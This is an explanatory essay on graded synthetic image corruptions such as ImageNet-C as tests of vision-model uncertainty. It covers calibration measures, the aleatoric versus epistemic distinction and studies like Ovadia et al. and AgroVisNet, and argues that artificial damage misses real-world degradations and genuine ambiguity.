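# Synthetic image corruptions as a stand-in for real-world uncertainty in vision models, and what they leave out

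## How graded corruption tests work and what uncertainty means in them

A graded corruption test measures how a vision model's behavior changes as its input gets worse. An evaluator takes clean images with known answers, uses an algorithm to corrupt each one in steps, and asks the model the same question at every step. The method comes from work on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Evaluators now also apply it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

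Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a plate of ravioli and asked whether the dish is ravioli, gyoza, pierogi or samosas. The evaluator makes five copies, each more coarsely pixelated than the last. On the clean photograph the model answers "ravioli" with a confidence of 0.97. By the fifth copy only beige squares are visible, and the model may well answer "gyoza". The evaluator wants to know how much pixelation it takes before the model starts answering wrongly, and whether its confidence falls as its accuracy does. A confidence of 0.35 in "gyoza" would give the user a reason to look again or take another picture, while a confidence of 0.97 would not.

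Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran nearly this test with 100 food photographs, four answer options for each, and six kinds of damage at three strengths. One kind was shrinking the picture and enlarging it again. The practical interest is in deferral, where a system hands a case to a person when its confidence is low.

A corruption is an algorithmic change to a clean image, such as added noise, blur or pixelation, that isn't designed to fool a particular model. The severity level, usually 1 to 5, sets how strongly the evaluator applies it. The clean-image label is the correct answer for the original image, and the test keeps it for every corrupted copy. A photo of ravioli is still labeled "ravioli" even when little of the food is visible.

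### ImageNet-C and its score

Most current tests follow a template from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They applied 15 corruptions to these images, in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
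- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich linked most of the corruptions to something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and pixelation when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. Where they could, they also varied the effect within a severity level. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

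What they wanted to estimate was a model's average accuracy over corruptions, which they wrote as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a clean image, *y* its label, *c* a corruption from the set *C*, and *f* the model. The corruption changes *x* but not *y*, in line with the clean-image-label rule. This measure is an average, whereas in work on adversarial examples an attacker searches for the worst small change to an image for one particular model.

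The published score is built from error rates. Write *E* for the share of images on which the model's first choice is wrong, at severity *s* of corruption *c*. The Corruption Error (CE) is then

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

A network's errors are divided by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more often than extra brightness does). Hendrycks and Dietterich report a CE of 77 per cent on pixelation for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, which means that its error rates over the five levels add up to 77 per cent of AlexNet's. A value above 100 means worse than AlexNet (Basart, 2021, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*). VGG-11, another network in the comparison, has a CE of 107 on pixelation, although it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images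 (31.0 per cent against 43.5). The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, and ResNet-50's is 76.7.

A model can have a low CE just because it is accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, to compare how much the models' errors rise under corruption. On that measure ResNet-50 averages 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

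Neither formula includes confidence. Two models that make the same mistakes get the same score, even if one makes them with 0.99 confidence and the other with 0.30. ImageNet-C therefore measures error, and it can be used to assess uncertainty only if evaluators also record confidence. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing several methods for estimating uncertainty on 16 corruption types at five levels. They wrote that predictions would ideally become more uncertain as the shift grows, "assuming shift degrades accuracy". That condition is easy to overlook. If a model still recognizes the pixelated ravioli, its confidence need not fall, and an evaluator who counted any drop in confidence as a success would penalize the model for handling the corruption well.

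### Noise and pixelation, step by step

The severity levels are settings in a program. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the code, takes a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, the name of a corruption, and a whole number for severity. YAMLE, an open-source library, contains an adapted copy of the original code where readers can see the settings for each severity level.

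To add Gaussian noise, the program first rescales every colour value to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). It then adds to each value a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. It clips the results, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and scales them back to the original range. The severity level sets the bell curve's standard deviation, which measures its width. At level 1 the standard deviation is 0.08, and a mid-grey value of 0.5 practically never reaches 0 or 1. At level 5 it is 0.38, and about 19 draws in 100 push the same value to 0 or 1.

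Pixelation involves no randomness. The program shrinks the picture, giving each pixel of the small version the average of the area it covers, and then enlarges it to its original size without smoothing, so that each small pixel becomes a flat block. At level 5 each side shrinks to a quarter of its length, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 56 by 56, and each block in the enlarged picture is four pixels wide and four high. The enlarged picture still has 50,176 pixels, but they only repeat the values of the 3,136 pixels in the small version, one sixteenth as many.

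| Severity level | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Pixelation: size after shrinking | Pixelation: share of values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 134 × 134 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 112 × 112 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 89 × 89 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 67 × 67 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 56 × 56 | 6% |

The two settings in each row of this table share a severity number, but nothing in the code makes them equally damaging. People still use the number as a unit. For example, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places its own blur at approximately "severity level 2 on the ImageNet-C scale".

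### What "uncertainty" can mean here

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two questions. One is whether a coin will land heads or tails, and the other is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody may be at fifty-fifty on both. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it remains however much a model has learned, because the input does not settle the answer. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, so that uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it.

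Pixelating a photograph can create both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Pixelation replaces each block of the image with its average, so any two photographs with the same block averages produce the same pixelated copy. If one showed ravioli and the other gyoza, no model could tell the copies apart. Exact matches must be rare, but the fewer block averages remain, the more dishes the image could show. This ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the uncertainty is epistemic, and arises because a model trained on ordinary photographs has seldom seen pixelated food.

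Researchers can sometimes measure how much of the difficulty is epistemic. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applied 15 corruptions to images of handwritten digits. A small network trained on clean digits averaged 91.21 per cent accuracy on the corrupted ones. Further training on the corruption being tested raised the average to 99.15 per cent, compared with 99.22 per cent on clean digits. The corrupted images therefore still contained nearly all the information needed to classify them, and the network had misclassified them mostly because they were unfamiliar. Since training on a corruption removes that unfamiliarity, a model trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions would look more robust than it is, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to do so. The MNIST-C result covers only digits, at severities that Mu and Gilmer chose to preserve the images' meaning, and harsher corruptions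 could well leave more aleatoric uncertainty.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one may change. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that even aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if somebody measures more features of the case. A model that has to answer from 56 by 56 blocks may be unable to reduce its uncertainty about the ravioli, but the person holding the phone can resolve it by taking a second photograph. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that no amount of data from the setting where a model is used will fill some gaps in its knowledge, though a single sample from elsewhere would. In a loosely parallel result with the digits, training on 30 corruptions raised average accuracy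 on an unseen 31st only from 90.4 to 91.7 per cent.

Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, describes three approaches: measuring how much plausible models disagree, how many plausible models remain, or how well the training data support the prediction. The first two can give opposite results for the same case.

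An image, or an image paired with a question, is ambiguous if it supports more than one reasonable answer even for careful people. Basart gives the example of a photograph that deserves two labels because it contains both a cat and a bird. Two attentive people asked to name the one animal in it may answer differently, even if the photograph is perfectly sharp. If a dataset's annotators split in this way, their disagreement will appear as aleatoric uncertainty in the labels, even though no algorithm has hidden any part of the image.

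Corruption benchmarks are designed to exclude this state. Mu and Gilmer call it critical that people still perceive the same label after the corruption, and they checked this by looking through the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people. The rule is sensible because scoring against the clean-image label would otherwise be unfair to the model. But it may not hold at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich also describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and at the pulverizing end a person may have no good grounds for choosing the clean-image label either.

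The benchmarks create distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. A shift is natural when it arises in real data and synthetic when an algorithm produces it. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish shifted images, whose true label is still one the model can choose, from entirely unfamiliar images, whose true label is not. ImageNet-C contains shifted images, since its corruptions change the pixels but not the set of possible labels.

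### Putting a number on confidence

A classifier assigns a probability to every category, and researchers usually take the largest as its confidence. They can measure a VLM's confidence in two ways. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when asked how sure it is. Answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to the words of its own answer; Ferdous averages this over the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the answer. The two measures can differ widely for the same answer.

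Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the textbook case: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts *n* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin, |*B<sub>m</sub>*|:

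$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For example, suppose a model's 100 answers fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The second has 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right, so accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its bin's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

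Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. The example has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which makes 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs and ties in 1,039, so the AUROC is about 0.56. These confidences are off by 11 points on average, which may be tolerable, but they are nearly useless for picking out the errors.

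A model can do perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other. If the same model, which is right 71 times in 100, states 0.71 for every answer, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Ovadia and colleagues warn of such trivial solutions, and Ferdous found a real VLM that came close to one. If the model instead states 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is about 0.28 with both values in one bin. The second version is far more useful for deferral, provided that somebody knows to set the threshold between 0.98 and 0.99.

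AUROC is also unreliable when a model makes few errors. On clean images, one model in Ferdous's study scored 0.99 on about 100 questions, so its AUROC there compares the right answers with a single wrong one and deserves little weight.

### The inference in dispute

In the companion study *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) set a confidence threshold on clean images so that a model answered 90 per cent of them and deferred on the rest. Ferdous then kept the threshold fixed as the images got worse and counted the wrong answers that still cleared it. A developer has to fix a threshold in much the same way, because a system in use cannot look up the severity level of a photograph it receives.

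If few wrong answers pass the confidence threshold, testers may be tempted to conclude that the threshold is safe. This assumes that if a model's confidence falls properly as severity rises, it can also be trusted on the uncertain images the model will be given in use. Confidence falls properly if its average drops about as far as accuracy does and if, at each severity level, wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones.

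Even if a model meets that standard, the conclusion depends on several other assumptions. A higher severity level must mean that the answer really is less certain. Behaviour on algorithmic damage must carry over to pictures that came out badly in a dark kitchen or a moving car, and Ferdous grants that the degradations in these tests "are not photographs actually taken under those conditions". If "uncertain images" is to include the cat and the bird, a model that has learned to doubt damaged pictures must also doubt a sharp one with two fair answers. The test gives no direct evidence for this last assumption because it scores every copy against a single right answer.

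## The case for corruptions as a controlled source of uncertainty

The case for corruption tests concerns pictures that are hard to read because the image quality is poor, so defenders can grant that the method has little to offer on the cat and the bird. When evaluators collect such pictures in the wild, a photograph from a dark kitchen differs from a daylight one in its lighting, but usually also in the dish, the plate, the camera and the angle. If a model is less confident on the dark photograph, the evaluator can't tell which difference was responsible. A corrupted copy differs from the original only in the corruption, and the evaluator chose its type and strength.

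Comparing a corrupted image with its clean twin also makes small effects visible. Suppose pixelation lowers a model's confidence by 0.17 both on the ravioli, from 0.97 to 0.80, and on a harder picture, from 0.65 to 0.48. An evaluator who compared the clean ravioli with the pixelated copy of the harder picture would measure a drop of 0.49, most of which comes from the difference between the two dishes. Shrinking that error by averaging over unrelated photographs would take many photographs.

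Bad photographs are also hard to label. Annotators usually see only the same degraded image the model does, so they make mistakes and disagree, and an apparent model error may be a labeling error. Synthetic corruptions avoid this problem because the labels come from the clean images, where annotators could see what they were labeling.

Corruptions also make it possible to build a large test set without taking new photographs. Applying all 75 combinations of corruption and severity to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images yields 3.75 million test images. Anyone with the code can repeat the test on future models.

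Finally, the evaluator knows in advance which way confidence should move. An annotator can't say whether 0.97 or 0.90 is the right confidence for one photograph of ravioli. But if the damage makes the answer harder to find, average confidence should fall, and checking this takes only the images the evaluator already has. Ovadia and colleagues hoped for more than a drop in confidence. They wrote that, ideally, a model that was well calibrated on ordinary data would stay well calibrated on shifted data, and people relying on it could then take its growing uncertainty into account.

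### Why damage should not make anyone more certain

The expected direction has a basis in information theory. Write *Y* for the label, *X* for the clean image and *Z* for the corrupted copy. The corruption program works from *X* and perhaps some random numbers that have nothing to do with the label, so whatever *Z* reveals about *Y* must have come through *X*. It follows that

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad H(Y\mid Z)\ge H(Y\mid X)$$

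Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely probability spreads over the possible labels, averaged over all images. The mutual information *I* is how much seeing the image reduces that entropy. This result is the data-processing inequality. It holds because anyone with the clean image could run the corruption program on it and then apply whatever rule works best on corrupted copies, so they can always do at least as well as someone who has only the corrupted copy.

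The same reasoning applies to confidence. An ideal observer who works out the correct probability of every label from the image is perfectly calibrated, so their average confidence equals their accuracy. Corruption cannot raise that accuracy, so it cannot raise their average confidence either.

In a simple example, a single number replaces the photograph. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the observer sees the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best guess is the sign of the reading, which is wrong when the noise flips that sign. This happens with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The correct probability of +1 after a reading *z* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2*z*/σ²</sup>).

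| Noise (σ) | Error of the ideal observer | Average confidence of the ideal observer | Average confidence of an observer who always assumes σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 97.0% |

The last column shows how much the argument depends on knowing the corruption. An observer who learned the task at noise 0.5 and doesn't realize that the noise has grown makes the same guesses as the ideal observer, because both go by the sign of the reading. At noise 2 that observer is wrong 30.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 97.0 per cent. The observer's confidence even rises between noise 1 and noise 2, because stronger noise pushes readings further from zero, and an observer used to weak noise takes such readings as strong evidence.

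A network trained on ordinary photographs is in much the same position when it first encounters a corruption. The information argument therefore provides a standard for a real model's behavior, not a prediction of it. A defender would say that the test is useful precisely because models can fail to meet that standard. But the standard is incomplete, because nobody can compute the ideal observer for photographs of food. The evaluator knows which way confidence should move but not how far, and in practice has to compare it with the model's own accuracy.

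The inequality also holds only on average. Every real photograph already contains some noise, so a reading at noise 1 can represent the clean image, with further noise added to bring the total to 2. A clean reading of 0.1 justifies 55 per cent confidence in +1. The added noise can easily push that reading to 2, and someone who sees only the noisier reading should then be 73 per cent confident. A rise in confidence when a single image is corrupted is therefore no evidence of a fault.

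The inequality also doesn't require uncertainty to rise at all. Brightening an image, for example, loses information only where pixel values exceed the maximum and the program clips them; elsewhere, darkening the image would undo the change. The guarantee compares the clean image with each corrupted copy, and it extends to two severity levels only if the worse copy can be made from the better one. Pixelation meets this condition between levels 2 and 5, since each block of the 56 by 56 image is (apart from rounding) the average of four blocks of the 112 by 112 image. It doesn't meet it between levels 3 and 4, because their grids don't line up, although it would be odd if the coarser image were more informative.

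### The founding study

Ovadia and colleagues turned the expected direction into a large experiment. They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test images. They compared several ways of obtaining a confidence:

- the network's own highest probability, without adjustment
- temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities; the constant comes from clean held-out images, and the answers themselves stay the same
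- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many passes
- deep ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network instead of one value
- cheaper versions that apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only

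Accuracy and calibration both got worse with severity for every method tested. Under mild corruption, most methods had similarly low calibration errors, and temperature scaling did well. As severity rose, its error grew quickly, and ensembles became the best calibrated. The figures below are quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted versions. Because Ovadia and colleagues computed the quartiles separately for each method, the columns correspond only roughly to mild, medium and severe corruption.

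| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensembles | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

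Probably the best argument for grading corruptions by severity is that, on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beats ensembles at the lower quartile but clearly loses at the upper one. An evaluator who had tested only clean or slightly corrupted images might well have recommended temperature scaling, which needs one network instead of the ensemble's ten.

The ranking was less stable across datasets. Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways in steps. SVI was the least accurate method on the normal digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. The researchers found SVI hard to get working on ImageNet, and they warned that the order of the methods on digits did not reflect the order elsewhere.

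### What later work has revised

The advantage of ensembles has needed the most qualification. To test whether ten networks do better merely because they add up to a bigger model, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption. But in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy and found that a larger single network could reproduce the gains in uncertainty estimation and robustness. They also found that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data depended strongly on its performance on familiar data. The ensembles in the 2019 study may therefore have done better largely because they were better classifiers to begin with.

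More recent comparisons disagree on how far ensembles help. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts from real data, such as a change of scanner or hospital population. Ensembling was still among the most effective methods, and it worked best with models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by contrast, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) applied simulated cloud and other graded corruptions to satellite images and found that neither ensembles nor temperature scaling could offset the loss of calibration. Their setup may explain part of the difference, because they kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. This left the members of an ensemble less room to differ than ten separately trained networks have.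 They did confirm that rankings change with severity. By the third grade of damage, a model's rank on clean images was a poor guide to its rank on damaged ones.

Calibration does not always get worse with severity. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on 19 corruption types at five levels. ECE rose with severity for three older designs, as in 2019, but fell for three newer ones. The newer networks are underconfident on clean images, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2 per cent of clean ImageNet images, with an ECE of 0.094. Corruption lowers these networks' accuracy faster than their confidence, which brings the two closer together.

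That improvement isn't evidence that confidence falls as corruption worsens, because a model whose confidence never changed would show the same dip in ECE as its accuracy fell past that fixed value. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images can also worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised ECE for EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5, compared with no correction.

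Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to calibration error itself and names the 2019 study among those that misused it. Suppose an ensemble contains two equally plausible models, and for some type of picture one gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. The ensemble's average is 0.75. If the more confident model is correct, the label will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the gap of 0.15 will remain however much data the evaluator collects, even though averaging them was reasonable. This is a fair objection when the question is whether an ensemble represents its uncertainty correctly. It matters less for deferral, where the threshold applies to the 0.75 and the user needs to know how often answers with that figure are right.

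### Recalibrating on damaged copies

Corruptions might help to correct poor confidence as well as reveal it. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tried this with pixelation. They set aside 5,000 labeled images, made five pixelated copies of the set, one per severity level, and fitted a separate temperature to the original and each copy. For each batch of unlabeled test images, they computed the model's average confidence and used the temperature from the set on which its average confidence was closest. A simpler variant fits one temperature to all six sets together.

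On corruptions that neither the training nor the calibration had included, both variants of the method had lower average calibration errors than the alternatives across all five levels. Some of the benefit carried over to images that had not been synthetically corrupted. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories, the matching method reduced ECE from 0.223 to 0.107, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.161. On one version of ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs in the same categories, the matching method had almost no advantage over temperature scaling (0.044 against 0.048).

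Office-Home was harder. It contains everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and real photographs, and models are trained on one style and tested on another. Over the twelve pairings, the matching method averaged an ECE of 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.140 with no adjustment. The simpler variant averaged 0.125, and TransCal, a rival method that needs access to the model's internal features, averaged 0.113. In four pairings the matching method had exactly the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, as it would if it had selected the uncorrupted set. This is probably because it estimates the size of the shift from the model's confidence, so when a model is confidently wrong about clip art, the method treats the clip art like clean images.

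Later work still calibrates on more than clean data but uses different additional data. For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues had the most success under shift when they added a small number of images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration set. This often worsened calibration on ordinary images.

### A plant-disease test without new photographs

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) shows why developers still use corruptions. The team built a small network that runs on cheap phones and identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. They collected 12,432 photographs for it in two districts of Bangladesh, which took field surveys over a winter season, local agronomists to point out the diseased plots, and experts to check every label. The photographers used controlled lighting, and the team then discarded pictures that had motion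 blur or severe defocus, or that the experts disagreed on.

The resulting test set is clean and contains few of the pictures a farmer is likely to take. To learn how the model might handle such pictures "without new data collection", Mandal and colleagues applied five corruptions at five levels to the 1,870 test images, producing 46,750 corrupted copies. Accuracy was 99.57 per cent on the originals. It stayed above 90 per cent under blur and above 95 per cent under JPEG compression up to level 4. Under noise, it was 97.11 per cent at level 2, 67.33 per cent at level 3 and 20.16 per cent at level 5. Brightening did the most damage on average, with accuracy falling to 90.21 per cent at level 1 and 23.85 per cent at level 5.

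Mandal and colleagues attribute the weakness to their training photographs, which did not include strong noise or large changes in exposure. This is plausible, particularly for mild brightening, which need not destroy much information. They suggest adding brightness and noise variations to the training images. The corruption test thus gives a developer useful information with at most a few hours of computing. It does not show whether the same weaknesses appear in real farm photographs. Mandal and colleagues call it a proxy and list a trial under field conditions as still to be done.

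They reported only accuracy for the damaged copies, so the test doesn't show whether the app would warn a farmer that a picture was too bright to trust. It might not, since in its nine mistakes on the clean test images, the network gave the wrong disease or condition an average probability of 0.89. Recording the confidence figures for all 46,750 copies would have taken very little extra work, because the network had already produced them.

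## The case that artificial damage misses most real uncertainty

Artificial damage differs from real damage, and much real uncertainty doesn't come from damage at all. The AgroVisNet test illustrates both problems. Its 46,750 artificially damaged leaf photographs include none that a farmer took at dusk with an unsteady hand, and none of leaves that the experts disagreed on, because the team discarded those pictures before corrupting the rest. Fixing either problem would not fix the other, since even a perfect simulation of dusk would include no disputed leaves.

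### Real damage depends on the scene

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, criticize standard corruptions for changing the whole image uniformly, regardless of distance. In real fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. If 74 per cent gets through from 10 metres away, about 5 per cent gets through from 100 metres. ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a random cloudy pattern. In YAMLE's copy of the code, the generator takes only the pattern's size and roughness as inputs and no information about the scene, so the thickest patch may land on a nearby pedestrian and the thinnest on a distant one.

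Blur has the same problem. From the side window of a moving car, a pole 5 metres away smears across ten times as many pixels as a house 50 metres away. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that focus blur depends on aperture and depth, and motion blur on relative movement and shutter timing. But smoothing by a camera's software is often the same across the whole image. They argue that an object detector that copes with a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on pictures with real motion blur or poor focus, even if all three look alike.

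Ignoring depth matters more for some corruptions and subjects than for others. When a phone rotates slightly in the photographer's hand, near and far objects blur by about the same amount, so a uniform blur is a fair imitation. Depth also matters little when a plate of ravioli is photographed from above, because all the ravioli are at nearly the same distance from the camera.

Real damage also comes in combinations. In a dark kitchen, a phone lengthens the exposure, which adds motion blur, and amplifies the signal, which makes noise more visible. Its software then smooths the noise and compresses the file. A corruption test usually applies one effect at a time, and the separate results don't determine the combined one. If noise and blur each lower a model's accuracy by 10 points, together they might lower it by 10 (if they cause errors on the same images) or 20 (if they cause errors on different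 images). The drop might be far larger if the model relies on sharp edges to recognize noisy images, because blur removes those edges.

The order of the corruptions also matters. Blurring a noisy image averages out much of the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves all of it visible. In a camera, the lens and movement blur the light before the sensor adds noise. Testing every pair of corruptions would take much more computation than testing each one alone. The 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five levels for each member of a pair, that makes 2,625 settings instead of 75, even if each pair is tested in only one order.

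Finally, when conditions are bad, the contents of the scene change too. A street at two in the morning, for example, has closed shops, lit headlights and different animals. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) mention changes in scene composition, object types and lighting, and note that these changes have no precise definition because nobody made them artificially.

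How confident a model should be depends on how common each class is, as well as on the pixels. Suppose a garden camera takes a grainy picture that a cat is twice as likely to produce as a fox. By Bayes' rule, the picture doubles the odds of a cat. If 90 per cent of daytime visitors are cats and the rest are foxes, the odds become 18 to 1, and the model should be 95 per cent confident. If cats and foxes visit equally often at night, the odds become 2 to 1, and it should be 67 per cent confident. Adding grain to daytime photographs keeps the daytime mix of animals, so a model that answers "cat" with 95 per cent confidence would look well calibrated in the test but be badly overconfident at night.

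### What the defenders' reply concedes

Defenders of synthetic corruptions can reply that they are meant to separate damage from content. Becker and colleagues use single degradations in their main experiments to isolate the effect of severity, although they acknowledge that their scheme simplifies mixed causes and compound effects. Taori and colleagues grant that synthetic shifts are a good starting point because researchers can define them precisely and apply them to any image.

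The reply is convincing when the test is used for diagnosis. The AgroVisNet team learned from its test that noise and brightening were the weak points, and could change its training images accordingly. But defending the test this way means accepting that it measures the response to one component of a bad photograph. An evaluator who wants to predict how a model will behave in a dark kitchen must also know how the components combine, how often each occurs, and what else changes in low light. A controlled test can't provide this information because it holds those factors fixed.

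Models that do well on synthetic corruptions could still do well under real-world conditions, but studies that have compared the two disagree. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) finds that they are for driving scenes, while Taori and colleagues often found little or no transfer for ImageNet models.

### Lost detail is not ambiguity

The second objection would stand even if the simulated damage were perfect. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given that image. The probabilities belong to the image and the task, not to any particular model, so even an ideal expert would be unsure. (Taken literally, the definition would include a photograph with a one-in-a-million chance of showing something else, so in practice it needs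 a threshold.)

In corruption tests, a damaged image keeps the label of the clean original, so some evaluators avoid the heaviest damage. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity level 5 because the object is often too obscured to classify. That is sensible when measuring accuracy, but it removes images on which a good model should have low confidence.

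A hypothetical example shows how detail lost to corruption differs from ambiguity already in the image. Fifty annotators label two photographs as either "ravioli" or "pierogi". Image A shows square ravioli. Image B is just as sharp but shows half-moon dumplings in butter, and cooks make both dishes in that shape. All 50 annotators label the clean version of A as ravioli. At corruption level 5, they can see only beige blocks and split 25 to 25. They split 25 to 25 on B when it is clean and at every corruption level.

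| Image | Votes (ravioli to pierogi) | Confidence the votes support | Uncertainty implied by severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 50 to 0 | close to 1 | none |
| A, level 5 | 25 to 25 | 0.5 | high |
| B, clean | 25 to 25 | 0.5 | none |
| B, level 5 | 25 to 25 | 0.5 | high |

An evaluator who infers uncertainty from the severity level treats the clean B as certain and marks a model down for its correct confidence of 0.5. The same evaluator could approve a model that sets its confidence by sharpness alone, giving 1.0 to any sharp picture and 0.5 to any picture at level 5. If the test contains only images like A, that model's confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. But suppose that in use one sharp picture in five is like B. The model gets half of those wrong, which is 10 per cent of all sharp pictures, and because its confidence is 1.0 each time, no deferral threshold can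 catch the errors.

Calibration error can avoid this mistake because it compares confidence with accuracy, not with severity level. If one clean test image in five were like B, and those were split evenly between the two labels, the sharpness-based model would have an ECE of 0.10 on the clean images. But this only works if the test includes such images, and dataset builders who want one clear label per picture have a reason to remove them. Even if they keep them, a labeling convention may hide the ambiguity. If the dataset labels every half-moon dumpling "ravioli", a model that has learned the convention will be right with a confidence of 1.0.

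The two 25 to 25 splits also call for different responses. A second photograph would settle image A. Annotators would still be split on B after seeing another sharp picture, so the system should probably offer both names or ask where the dish comes from.

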